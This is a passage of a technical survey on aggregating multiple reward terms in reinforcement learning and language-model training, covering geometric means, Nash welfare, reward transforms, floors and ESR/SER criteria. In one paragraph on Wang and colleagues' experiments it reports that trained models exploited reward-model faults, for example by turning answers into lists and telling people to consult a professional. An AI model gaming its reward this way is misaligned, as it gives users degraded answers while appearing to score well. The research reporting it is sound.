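In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) started from a few assumptions about what two people should agree on and derived a rule that multiplies their utilities. A person's utility is a number for how much they value an outcome. Preferences determine this number only up to a choice of unit and zero, since au + b describes the same preferences as u for any positive a. Nash set each person's zero at the outcome in which the two fail to cooperate, now called the disagreement point, so only the units remained arbitrary.

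He assumed that the available pairs of utilities form a bounded set that includes its own edges and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity is reasonable because the two people can agree to draw lots between two deals. He considered only cases in which both could gain, and required three things of the solution:

- No available deal is better for both people.
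- If some deals become unavailable but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.
- If the set of deals is symmetrical between the two people, they gain equally.

The only point that satisfies all three conditions is the one with the largest product of utilities among deals that leave neither person worse off. To prove this, Nash rescaled both utilities so that this point became (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. Otherwise, because the set is convex, a short step from (1, 1) towards that point would also be available, and it would raise the product above its maximum of 1. The set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetrical between the two people and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If every point in the square were available, the first and third conditions would select (1, 1). By the second condition, (1, 1) is still the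 solution when only the original set is available.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects, and the deal with the largest product gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Another deal gives them 14 and 4, a higher total but a lower product (56 against 60). If Bill instead trades just his book for Jack's pen, toy and knife, he gains 18 and Jack gains nothing. No deal has a total above 18, so this trade would be among the best if deals were ranked by sum. Doubling all of Jack's utilities doesn't change his preferences, but it changes the three totals to 22, 22 and 18. The first deal still has the largest product.

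If reward terms take the place of the two people, Nash's argument supports an equal-weight geometric mean. The equal weights come from the symmetry condition, so a designer who wants unequal weights has to drop that condition. The zero point is harder to carry over because reward terms have no equivalent of the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they don't cooperate. The designer must instead decide which score counts as worthless.

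Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the idea from two bargainers to a society. They assumed an origin, which is one of the worst states for everyone, and proved that the Nash social welfare function satisfies several criteria of rationality. Their zero can be much lower than the disagreement point, since people who fail to reach a deal may still be fairly well off. For a language model, the two corresponding zeros might be the score of its answer before training and the score of the worst possible answer. The second is lower, so it gives a more lenient rule, just as adding a positive constant does.

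### Which rules survive a change of unit

Mathematicians have also asked which rules for combining scores keep their rankings when each score's unit can change independently. In *On the possible merging functions*, Aczél and Roberts (1989) considered how the answer depends on the type of scale. A ratio scale, such as length, has a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit, while an interval scale, such as Fahrenheit, has an arbitrary zero as well. Aczél and Roberts found many cases in which only the arithmetic mean met their conditions, and even more in which only the geometric mean did.

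A result in *Determining merged relative scores* (1990) applies directly to reward terms. It assumes that the scores are positive and the rule is continuous. It also assumes that if the rule ranks one answer above another, it still does so after the scores on each term are multiplied by any positive constant, with a different constant for each term if desired. The only rules that satisfy these assumptions have the form

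h(r₁^(c₁) × r₂^(c₂) × … × r_K^(c_K)),

where the exponents are constants and h is a continuous function that either always rises or always falls.

Logarithms show why. On a plot of log r₁ against log r₂, a change of units shifts every answer by the same distance in the same direction, and the ranking must stay the same after the shift. Suppose two answers tie. If the first ranked above the midpoint between them, shifting both points toward the second answer by half the distance between the answers would show that the midpoint ranks above the second. The first answer would then rank above the second, which contradicts the tie. The same reasoning rules out the opposite order, so the midpoint ties with both answers. Repeating the argument gives a straight line of tied answers, and shifting that line gives parallel ones, so the rule ranks answers by a weighted sum of the logarithms.

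Two more conditions give the weighted geometric mean. If a higher score on any term always raises the reward, the exponents all have the same sign, and the designer can take them to be positive. If an answer that scores x on every term must get a reward of x, h must be the power function that makes the exponents add up to one.

Every power mean except the geometric mean therefore fails the test for some change of units. When both scores are out of 1, the minimum is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so A ranks higher. When correctness is out of 10 instead, the minimum is 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so B ranks higher. The harmonic mean also reverses the ranking, with 0.58 for A and 0.40 for B in the first case, and 0.93 for A and 1.43 for B in the second.

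This result is a good reason to use the geometric mean when each term has a meaningful zero and an arbitrary unit, as a count of passed tests does, but not when the zero is also arbitrary. Moving a term's zero doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks answers, but changing the terms' units independently can, and the reverse is true of the geometric mean. Standardising each term within a group before adding, as MO-GRPO does, removes the dependence on both unit and zero, but an answer's score then depends on the other answers sampled in its group.

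### Turning raw scores into positive terms

Many raw scores are errors or have no lower limit, so the designer has to transform them before multiplying. The transform determines what counts as zero and can cancel the effect of the geometric mean.

An error e, such as a robot's distance from its target, can become a positive term through r = exp(−e/τ), where τ sets how quickly the score falls. An error of 0 gives a score of 1, and no finite error gives 0, so there is no veto. But the geometric mean of such terms is

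G = exp(−(w₁e₁/τ₁ + w₂e₂/τ₂ + … + w_K e_K/τ_K)),

which ranks answers by a weighted sum of their errors. With equal weights and τ = 1, errors of 0 and 4 give the same G as errors of 2 and 2, about 0.135. A small error on one term can make up for a large error on another at a fixed rate, just as in a sum. Squaring the errors first restores the preference for balance: 2 and 2 then give 0.018, and 0 and 4 give 0.0003. The choice of τ matters as well, because doubling τ₁ affects the ranking as much as halving w₁.

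The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at z = 0. Far below zero it behaves like the exponential, and far above zero it is nearly constant. The advantage that the geometric mean gives to balanced answers therefore depends on where the raw scores lie. With equal weights, an answer with raw scores of 0 and 0 gets G = 0.50, while one with 2 and −2 gets 0.32, so the balanced answer's reward is 54% higher. Adding 5 to all four raw scores reduces this advantage to 1.8%, and so does subtracting 5. The designer therefore has to centre the curve near the raw scores that the model gets.

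Min-max scaling uses the group itself to set the limits. It replaces a score r with

(r − lowest score in the group) / (highest score in the group − lowest score in the group),

so the best answer on each term gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, use this formula to compare how efficiently organisations spend money on AI models. For measures where lower is better they reverse it, and if every organisation has the same value they assign 0.5 to avoid dividing by zero. Their baseline index then averages the scaled measures, so a zero on one of them costs an organisation at most a third of the total.

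A zero on any one term makes the whole geometric mean zero, however small the difference between the original scores. Suppose three answers score 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 on correctness, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on brevity.

| Raw scores | Raw geometric mean | After min-max scaling | Scaled geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.9 | 0.900 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0.91, 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.92, 0.1 | 0.303 | 1, 0 | 0 |

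The first answer is easily the best on the raw scores, but scaling ties it for worst because it is 0.02 less correct than the third. GRPO would give it an advantage of −0.71. Correctness scores of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02 would produce the same scaled values, so the scaled reward also doesn't show whether the whole group is good or bad. With several terms, a different answer can be the worst on each, and all of these answers get zero. At least one recommender system combines min-max scaling with a floor, which keeps the lowest score above zero.

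Derringer and Suich's desirability functions for industrial products avoid this problem because the engineer sets the lower limit from the product's specification. A fixed limit has the same meaning in every group, but someone has to know where to set it.

### Centring reward-model scores

Anyone combining scores from learned reward models has to choose a zero point. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for the usual kind of reward model, which learns from pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the data. A score of 0 therefore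 has no meaning, and the amount added can vary from prompt to prompt.

Their solution is to choose a reference answer for each prompt and call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference. The probability of this is p = σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. Any constant added to both scores cancels. The method then takes the logarithm of p for each term and adds the results:

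u = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K.

This is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so it ranks answers in the same order as the probabilities' equal-weight geometric mean. If the judgements on different terms are independent given the prompt and answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good on every term.

The logarithm comes from the way the model is trained. Training maximises the average of u minus γ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

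(its probability under the starting model) × exp(u/γ).

With u = log p and γ = 1, this is the starting probability times p. Sampling answers from the starting model and keeping each one with probability p gives the same distribution.

The paper compares two answers. People would prefer the first to the reference 90% of the time on both terms, and the second 45% of the time on the first term and 99% on the second. The raw reward-model scores have the same sum for both answers, because the second answer's very high score on one term makes up for its low score on the other. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with γ = 1 the transformed reward multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by about 1.8, compared with the starting model. The first answer ranks higher even if the two judgements aren't independent, because its chance of being good on both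 terms is at least 80%, while the second's is at most 45%. In closer cases, assuming independence could change the order.

The transform also limits the reward for improving an answer that is already good. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time, the second answer's raw score is 10 times the first's, but its transformed score is only 1.01 times the first's. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such answers reliably, so optimising for the difference would mostly fit the policy to the reward model's errors.

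Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They compared it with an ordinary weighted sum, which was a fairly strong baseline because they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best. A larger reward model, not used in training, scored the answers. An answer counted as a win if its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness were both above the starting model's medians.

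The transformed reward won more often at every level of drift from the starting model. The difference was greatest at high drift, where the model trained on the ordinary sum got worse as it exploited faults in the reward models. In the single-term runs, models trained without the transform learned shortcuts such as turning helpful answers into lists and telling people to consult a professional. The transform made both less common. This part of the benefit comes from limiting high scores and applies even with one term.

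A second experiment gives better evidence about combining terms. The researchers drew up to 191 answers from the starting model and selected the one with the highest combined reward. The transformed reward won here too, and the selected answers had more similar scores on the two terms. Because the starting model was not trained further, it could not learn new ways to exploit the reward models. However, the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors, and the definition of a win matched what the transformed reward was designed to achieve.

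An ablation on helpfulness alone shows how much the zero point matters. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid did not change performance, but applying the log-sigmoid to uncentred scores made performance worse than using the raw scores. If the reference score is too low, the reward levels off while the answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the transform has almost no effect.

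The reference also balances the terms in place of the weights. A lower reference for one term makes that term level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other. For helpfulness, the researchers used the starting model's median score when selecting answers and its 75th percentile in training, and said these choices were probably not optimal. A designer therefore still has to tune the reference, although a percentile of the model's own scores is easier to interpret than a weight on an arbitrary scale.

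### How low to set a floor

A floor replaces any score below a small positive value f with f. If one term is at its floor and all the others are perfect, the reward is f^w, where w is that term's weight. With a floor of 0.0001, the reward is 0.10 if the term's weight is 0.25, as with four equally weighted terms, and 0.40 if its weight is 0.1.

The floor is easier to choose after deciding how much a failed term should reduce the reward. If a term with weight w should multiply the reward by m at worst, its floor has to be m^(1/w).

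| Largest cut to the reward | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.00098 |
| To a tenth | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

If every term has the same floor, failing on a heavily weighted term lowers the combined reward much more than failing on a lightly weighted one. The designer may want this, but the size of the difference is easy to miss when the floor is just a small number added to prevent errors in the code.

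A floor also removes any incentive to improve a score that stays below it. With a floor of 0.25, raising correctness from 0 to 0.2 does not change the reward. Replacing r with f + (1 − f)r, which ranges from f to 1, makes every improvement count, but it affects all scores, including those far above f. Rescaling a score does not change the ranking under a geometric mean, so this transform gives the same ranking as adding f/(1 − f) to the original score. A larger f therefore lets other terms compensate more for this one at every score level.

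Even with a low floor on correctness, GRPO can train a model to give shorter wrong answers. Suppose all four answers in a group are completely wrong, and their brevity scores are 1.0, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16. With equal weights and no floor, every reward is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. With a floor of 0.0001 on correctness, the rewards are 0.010, 0.008, 0.006 and 0.004, which group standardisation turns into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The advantages would be the same if all four answers were perfectly correct, because the floor contributes the same factor to every reward in the group and standardisation cancels it. Lowering the floor doesn't help unless it reaches zero, but leaving out the division by the standard deviation does, since the differences between the rewards then stay small.

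Floors are still useful when the grader might give a zero by mistake, or when a minor term shouldn't be able to reduce the whole reward to zero.

### Bounded penalties in SCOPE-RL

A designer can also limit how much each term can reduce the product. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, did this for maths problems, where they wanted correct solutions with less wasted reasoning. A language model labels each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, an error, or a reversion, meaning that the solution needlessly abandons something correct. A wrong final answer gets a reward of zero. A correct one gets

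(share of useful steps) × Φ × κ.

The factor Φ is the product of four penalties of the form 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps with a given fault. The values of λ are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversions and 0.40 for errors. A solution made entirely of redundant steps would therefore reduce Φ only to 0.80. The last factor, κ = 1/(1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1)), favours solutions with fewer steps N.

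Suppose a correct solution has 20 steps: 12 useful, 4 mechanical, 2 redundant, 1 reversion and 1 error. The share of useful steps is 0.6, Φ = 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.9875 × 0.98 = 0.939 and κ = 0.396, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.939 × 0.396 = 0.223. If the other eight steps were all errors, Φ would be 0.84 and the reward would be 0.200, only about a tenth lower. The share of useful steps has a larger effect because the reward is directly proportional to it. That share has no floor, so a correct solution with no useful steps gets zero, the same as a wrong answer.

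The paper says that this design prevents brevity from cancelling quality, as it could in a sum, and prevents one fault from eliminating the reward, as it could in an ordinary product. The second benefit comes from shifting the zero point of each penalty, since 1 − λr = λ[(1 − r) + (1 − λ)/λ]. The leading factor λ is constant and doesn't affect the ranking, so the penalty works like the score 1 − r plus an offset of (1 − λ)/λ, which is 1.5 for errors and 19 for mechanical steps. With offsets this large, multiplying the four penalties gives nearly the same result as subtracting all four λr terms from 1. In the example, the product is 0.9389 and the subtraction gives 0.9375.

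The experiments used Qwen3-8B and two sets of training problems. The first stage of training gave the model partial credit for answering sub-questions in order, and only the second stage used the reward above.

| Training problems and method | Average accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math, GRPO on final answers | 55.80% | 56.79% | 6,936 |
| DAPO-Math, first stage | 65.86% | 60.73% | 6,948 |
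| DAPO-Math, both stages | 66.35% | 64.52% | 5,815 |
| Big-Math, GRPO on final answers | 53.58% | 59.73% | 8,228 |
| Big-Math, first stage | 62.36% | 61.92% | 6,245 |
| Big-Math, both stages | 64.79% | 66.47% | 5,994 |

Most of the accuracy gain came from the first stage. On DAPO-Math, the second stage added only half a percentage point, too little to mean much on a test set of 392 problems, but it shortened answers by 16%. The evaluation used a different language model to judge the steps than training did, so the rise in useful steps is probably not just overfitting to the training judge. The model's answers did become somewhat less varied. On one set of AIME problems, the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 93% after the first stage to 80% after the second.

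Removing the four penalties reduced average accuracy on DAPO-Math to 60.86%, and removing the length factor reduced it to 63.33% and raised the average length to 7,882 tokens. The model's accuracy was 65.86% before the second stage, so training with either incomplete reward made it less accurate. These tests support including the terms, but they don't compare bounded penalties with unbounded ones or with a tuned weighted sum of the same terms.

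## Which trade-offs the rule selects

Once each term has a unit and a zero point, the weights determine which available outcome gets the highest reward. That outcome should at least be Pareto optimal, meaning that no available alternative improves one term without making another worse.

The weighted geometric mean G meets this requirement if the best outcome has no zero terms. Suppose outcome x has the highest available G and all its terms are positive. Suppose also that some alternative y is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. Then

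G(y) / G(x) = (y₁/x₁)^(w₁) × (y₂/x₂)^(w₂) × … × (y_K/x_K)^(w_K).

No ratio is below 1, at least one is above 1, and every weight is positive, so G(y) is greater than G(x). This contradicts the assumption that x has the highest G, so no such y is available.

The proof divides by the terms of x, so it fails if one of them is zero. If the only options are (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.9), both have G = 0, so the rule ranks them equally although the second is better. This happens only when every available outcome has a zero term, because any outcome without one would have a higher G.

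Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, make Pareto optimality one of four axioms for combining the interests of several people. The minimum fails this axiom because (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) have the same minimum. They list Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, as satisfying all four, but like G, it can violate Pareto optimality when someone's utility is zero, because the product is then zero whatever the others receive.

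### Dividing a fixed budget

The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto optimal outcomes. In a simple case, two terms a and b compete for a fixed budget, so the frontier is the line a + b = 1. The weighted sum is then wa + (1 − w)(1 − a), which changes at the constant rate 2w − 1 as a increases, so it is highest at a = 1 if w is above 0.5 and at a = 0 if w is below 0.5. At w = 0.5, every division of the budget gives the same sum. Changing w from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the whole budget from b to a.

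The geometric mean is highest where w log a + (1 − w) log(1 − a) is highest. The slope of this expression is

w/a − (1 − w)/(1 − a),

which is zero at a = w. A weight of 0.7 therefore gives the outcome (0.7, 0.3). With K terms that must add up to one, each term gets a share equal to its weight. If the first term could reach 10 instead of 1, the same weights would give (7, 0.3), so on a straight frontier each weight is the fraction of that term's best possible score that the rule aims for. On a curved frontier the relation is different: if a² + b² = 1, the rule picks a = √w, and a weight of 0.7 gives (0.84, 0.55).

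This makes the weights of a geometric mean easier to set than those of a sum. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical logistics company whose system neglects some locations. When engineers raise the weights on those locations, the system starts neglecting others. Similarly, in their work on avoiding side effects, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley took much longer on some problems to tune a single-objective agent to behave safely than a multi-objective one.

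### Outcomes that no weights select

Often the available outcomes don't lie on a straight line. Suppose there are three: X scores (1, 0.1), Y scores (0.45, 0.45) and Z scores (0.1, 1). All three are Pareto optimal. With weight w on the first term, the weighted sum is 0.1 + 0.9w for X, 0.45 for Y and 1 − 0.9w for Z. The sums for X and Z add up to 1.1 whatever w is, so at least one of them is 0.55 or more, and the weighted sum never selects Y.

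The equal-weight geometric mean is 0.45 for Y and √0.1 ≈ 0.316 for X and Z, so the rule selects Y. It selects Y for any w between about 0.35 and 0.65.

If we replace Y with V, which scores (0.3, 0.3), no weights make the geometric mean select V, even though it is also Pareto optimal. V's geometric mean is 0.3 for any weights, while X's is 0.1^(1−w) and Z's is 0.1^w. At least one of these exponents is 0.5 or less, so the better of X and Z always has a geometric mean of at least 0.316. Using the minimum instead would select V.

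| Outcome | Terms | Equal-weight sum | Equal-weight geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.316 | 0.10 |
| Y | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.45 |
| V | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| Z | (0.1, 1) | 0.55 | 0.316 | 0.10 |

A weighted sum can single out only outcomes that lie beyond the straight lines between the others on a plot of the two terms. Y and V both lie inside the line from X to Z, whose midpoint is (0.55, 0.55). *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes such outcomes as lying in concave regions of the frontier, where no linear weighting favours them.

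Since the geometric mean ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of logarithms, it has the same limitation on a plot of the logarithms. There, X is at (0, −2.30), Z is at (−2.30, 0), and their midpoint is (−1.15, −1.15), which corresponds to scores of (0.316, 0.316). Y is above the line through X and Z, and V is below it. On the original scale, this line becomes the curve ab = 0.1, which bends towards the origin. The geometric mean can therefore select some, but not all, of the outcomes that a sum can't.

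Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wants. Moving from X to V divides the first term by 3.3 and multiplies the second by 3, so a designer who cares equally about proportional changes in both terms should prefer X. A designer who wants V needs a slightly stricter rule, such as an equal-weight power mean with exponent p below about −0.08. A minimum of rescaled terms can select any Pareto optimal outcome. For a target with positive scores (t₁, t₂), the designer uses the smaller of r₁/t₁ and r₂/t₂, which is 1 at the target and lower at every other outcome.

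### Averaging before or after multiplying

A policy can produce X half the time and Z half the time. Its average terms are then (0.55, 0.55), whose geometric mean is 0.55. But X and Z each have a geometric mean of 0.316, so the average of their geometric means is also 0.316. Y scores 0.45 either way. The mixture therefore beats Y if the designer averages the terms before taking the geometric mean, and loses to Y if the designer takes each outcome's geometric mean before averaging.

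If only averages matter, Y isn't Pareto optimal, because the half-and-half mixture of X and Z is better on both terms. When a policy can mix outcomes freely, its possible averages include every point on the line from X to Z, and so have no inward-bending regions that a rule could miss. The equal-weight sum is still 0.55 for X, Z and every mixture of them, but the geometric mean of the averages is highest for the half-and-half mixture.

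The same issue arises within an episode (one complete run of a task). The alternating robot from the discussion of Fulfillment Priority Logic scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) in turn. It gets zero if the designer takes the geometric mean at each step, but 5 if the designer first adds up each score over ten steps, because the totals are (5, 5).

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three criteria by when the designer applies the aggregation rule. Let R be the list of an episode's total rewards, one for each term, u the rule, and E the average over episodes.

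- Returns of scalarised rewards apply u at every step and add the results.
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR) apply u to the totals of each episode and then average, which gives E[u(R)].
- Scalarised expected returns (SER) average the totals over many episodes and then apply u, which gives u(E[R]).

With a weighted sum, the same policy is best under all three criteria. The next table shows how much the criteria can differ when u is the equal-weight geometric mean and each episode has ten steps.

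| Policy | Rule at each step | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between the goals | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Picks one goal at random for the whole episode | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Scores 0.3 on both goals at every step | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For the geometric mean, the expected scalarised return (ESR) is never higher than the scalarised expected return (SER), because ESR penalises imbalance within each episode even when the imbalances cancel out across episodes.

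Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, recommend ESR when a user's benefit comes from a single execution of a policy and SER when it comes from many. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) credits the distinction to Roijers and colleagues. It gives the example of a patient weighing a cure against side effects, who cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients, so ESR is the right criterion. SER suits an example from Mertens and colleagues, in which a company processes large numbers of videos each day and cares about average power use and delay. Applying the rule at each step suits harms that happen in a single moment, such as injuries in a car crash, since many light bumps don't add up to one severe impact.

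Training a language model on the geometric mean of each answer's scores falls under expected scalarised returns (ESR), because each answer is a complete episode and training maximises the average reward.

Mertens and colleagues also multiplied the three criteria to try to satisfy them all at once. In their simulation, a company assigns three workers to three jobs with different levels of toxic exposure and wants to limit each worker's dose per day, per month and on average. Under ESR, the policy learned to rotate the workers so that everyone's monthly dose stayed near the threshold. Under SER, it kept the two most experienced workers below the threshold but let the third exceed it. Under the product of the three criteria, the third worker exceeded it by even more.

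Multiplying didn't protect the third worker because each of the three factors was a sum over workers, so a high score for two workers could make up for a low score for the third. The product only prevented the policy from neglecting any one timescale. To protect each worker, a designer has to multiply over workers.

### Why the best policy needs a memory

Multiplying totals makes planning harder. Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits a plan's value into the immediate reward and the value of everything that follows. This split works for sums, but *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a non-linear rule doesn't distribute over immediate and future rewards, so the equation no longer holds.

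*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can choose final rewards of (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). Their products are 9, 16 and 9, so the second choice is best. If the agent has already earned (2, 0), the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27. The third choice is now best even though the agent's situation and options are the same, so the right action depends on what the agent has already collected.

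Fan and colleagues show how much a policy can lose by ignoring past rewards. They treat each reward term as the utility of a different user and maximize average Nash welfare, defined as the equal-weight geometric mean of the users' totals. In their example, one of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one user to leave out and gives everyone else 1. If it leaves out the user who already has a reward, every total is 1 and so is the welfare. If it leaves out anyone else, that user's total is 0, which makes the geometric mean 0. A policy without memory has to guess, and it guesses right with probability 1/n. Its average welfare is therefore 1/n, or 0.1 for ten users, compared with 1 for a policy that remembers who received the first reward.

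Even when policies can use memory, finding the best one can be very hard. Fan and colleagues prove that optimising average Nash welfare is APX-hard. This means that, for some fixed margin, no efficient algorithm can always get that close to the best value unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false. The proof uses the problem of dividing indivisible goods, which other researchers had already proved hard to approximate. An agent encounters the items one at a time and gives each to one of n users, whose total rises by the amount that user values it. A good policy would therefore produce a good division of the goods.

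A small example shows why decisions can't be made one at a time. Suppose two users both value five items at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. The best division under an equal-weight geometric mean gives the items worth 8 and 7 to one user and the rest to the other, so each has 15. An agent that always gives the next item to whoever has less ends up with totals of 17 and 13. An equal-weight sum scores every division the same.

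The hardness result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary tasks are hard. It also applies only to ESR; under SER, the problem is much easier if the designer knows how the environment works. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the average totals are linear in those frequencies. The possible averages therefore form a convex set, and any local maximum of a sum of logarithms on that set is also a global maximum.

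### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues adapted Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. In their version, Welfare Q-learning, each table entry is a list with one estimate per user, and each update uses the estimates for the next action with the highest estimated welfare. To choose an action, the agent adds the rewards it has already collected to the estimated future rewards and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare.

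The proof that the table converges to a unique set of values does not establish that the resulting policy is optimal. The entries describe what the agent would get if it ignored past rewards from then on, so they underestimate what it could achieve by remembering them.

Welfare Q-learning was tested against three other methods in two simulated grid worlds. The first used a weighted sum of the rewards, with the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare in a grid search. The second switched at a tuned interval between policies that each served one user. The third used the Welfare Q-learning table but ignored past rewards.

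In the first environment, a taxi carried one passenger at a time on several routes, with a separate reward term for each route. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. The weighted sum had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because no choice of weights produced a policy that served every route. The switching policy did almost as well as Welfare Q-learning, since serving routes in turn is a good strategy for a taxi, but the researchers had to search for the best interval between switches, 227 steps.

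In the second world, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords that appeared and vanished at random. Switching worked less well because the agent passed by nearby resources of the wrong type. The agent using the weighted sum largely ignored swords, but with a sword's value raised to 50, it gathered swords and ignored gems. The agent using Welfare Q-learning gathered roughly the same mixture in both cases, as expected from the geometric mean's independence of units.

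These demonstrate the difference between the rules well, but the worlds were small enough for tabular learning, and learning slowed as the number of terms grew. The researchers also added a small constant to each total to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This shifts the zero point, so a total of zero no longer acts as a strict veto.

### Newer algorithms and uses of Nash welfare

Kim, Suh and colleagues convert ESR into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They add the time and the totals so far to the agent's state, and reward each action by how much it changes G. Suppose the totals are (4, 1), so G = 2. An action that earns (3, 0) raises G to 2.65 and gets a reward of 0.65, while one that earns (0, 3) raises G to 4 and gets a reward of 2. Over an episode, these rewards add up to G for the final totals, so maximising their expected sum is the same as maximising ESR.

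The AETDICE algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. It can also apply one rule to each episode and another to the averages, which allows compromises between ESR and SER. An earlier method, *FairDICE* (2025), also learns from recorded data but handles only SER. Its family of rules runs from the sum through Nash welfare to the minimum.

In a taxi world with two groups of passengers and 50 steps per episode, the ESR policy served both groups in each episode, while the SER policy served only one and varied which one between episodes. In one comparison, where the taxi had served group 1 three times by step 25, the ESR policy then switched to group 2 and the SER policy continued with group 1. In a maze task with three objectives, SER gave higher average returns, but its returns varied much more between episodes.

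AETDICE needs more varied data than a method without memory, because the data must cover different combinations of past rewards as well as different states. For the rule applied to averages, the implementation replaces the logarithm with a quadratic curve for values below 1. At zero this curve is −1.5 instead of minus infinity, so a neglected term lowers the result by only a limited amount.

Some work applies Nash welfare to averages. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) averages each agent's utility over a random choice of options and then multiplies the agents' averages, so a lottery can count as fair even if every draw favours someone. Mandal and Gan also multiply expected totals. They prove that the product is the only measure, up to order-preserving rescaling, that satisfies four axioms they adapted from Nakamura and Kaneko. They also prove that the policy that maximises the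 product gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy that maximises the minimum. This guarantee is weak for large n, but in some cases the product does no better.

Mandal and Gan find that when the environment is unknown, regret (the total shortfall from the best policy during learning) can grow exponentially with the number of people, n, if the objective is the product of their totals. If the objective is the minimum total, their upper bound on regret doesn't depend on n. Much of the difference comes from scale. If each person's total can reach H, the product can reach H^n, so the same proportional error becomes a much larger absolute error as n grows.

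Nash welfare can also help a researcher choose among systems after training. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) did this in Clean Up, a simulated game in which agents harvest apples. The learner with the highest total produced 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. The one with the highest Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples, 4% fewer, but its Nash welfare of 270 reflects a much more even division.

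The results were less favourable in another game, Commons Harvest, where choosing the setting by Nash welfare made the paper's own learners equal by reducing their production to that of a standard algorithm. In Clean Up, the setting chosen for its Nash welfare also left one agent with nothing for one type of learner. This was possible because the metric includes an offset of 5, so an agent with nothing doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

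### Portfolios of policies

Someone combining several people's interests may not know how strongly the rule should favor the worst-off person. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) propose training a small set of policies, called a portfolio, that covers all the equal-weight power means from the minimum to the average. A portfolio is α-approximate if, for every exponent p up to 1, at least one of its policies achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible value of that power mean.

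If X, V and Z are the only policies, a portfolio of X and V is exactly optimal for every p, because V is best when p is below about −0.08 and X ties with Z for best above that. V alone is a 0.54-approximate portfolio, because in its worst case, the sum, it scores 0.30 compared with 0.55 for X.

The algorithm starts with an exponent so low that the best policy for it is also good enough for every stricter rule, including the minimum. For N people, this exponent is −ln N / ln(1/α), which is −6.6 for two people and α = 0.9. The algorithm then searches for the next exponent at which it needs a new policy, and repeats this until it reaches p = 1.

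The size of the portfolio grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. If κ is 100, this expression is 44 for α = 0.9 and 9 for α = 0.6. The bound doesn't depend on the number of people. In a public health example, where staff were deciding whom to contact on a limited budget, three policies were enough for α = 0.6. The policies favoured different age and education groups, so the staff could compare their consequences instead of values of p.

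The method works for both ESR and SER, but the guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy for any given p and that every reward is strictly positive. If a reward can be zero, κ is infinite and the bound on the portfolio's size is meaningless, so the guarantee doesn't cover the cases in which the veto matters.

### Is one number enough?

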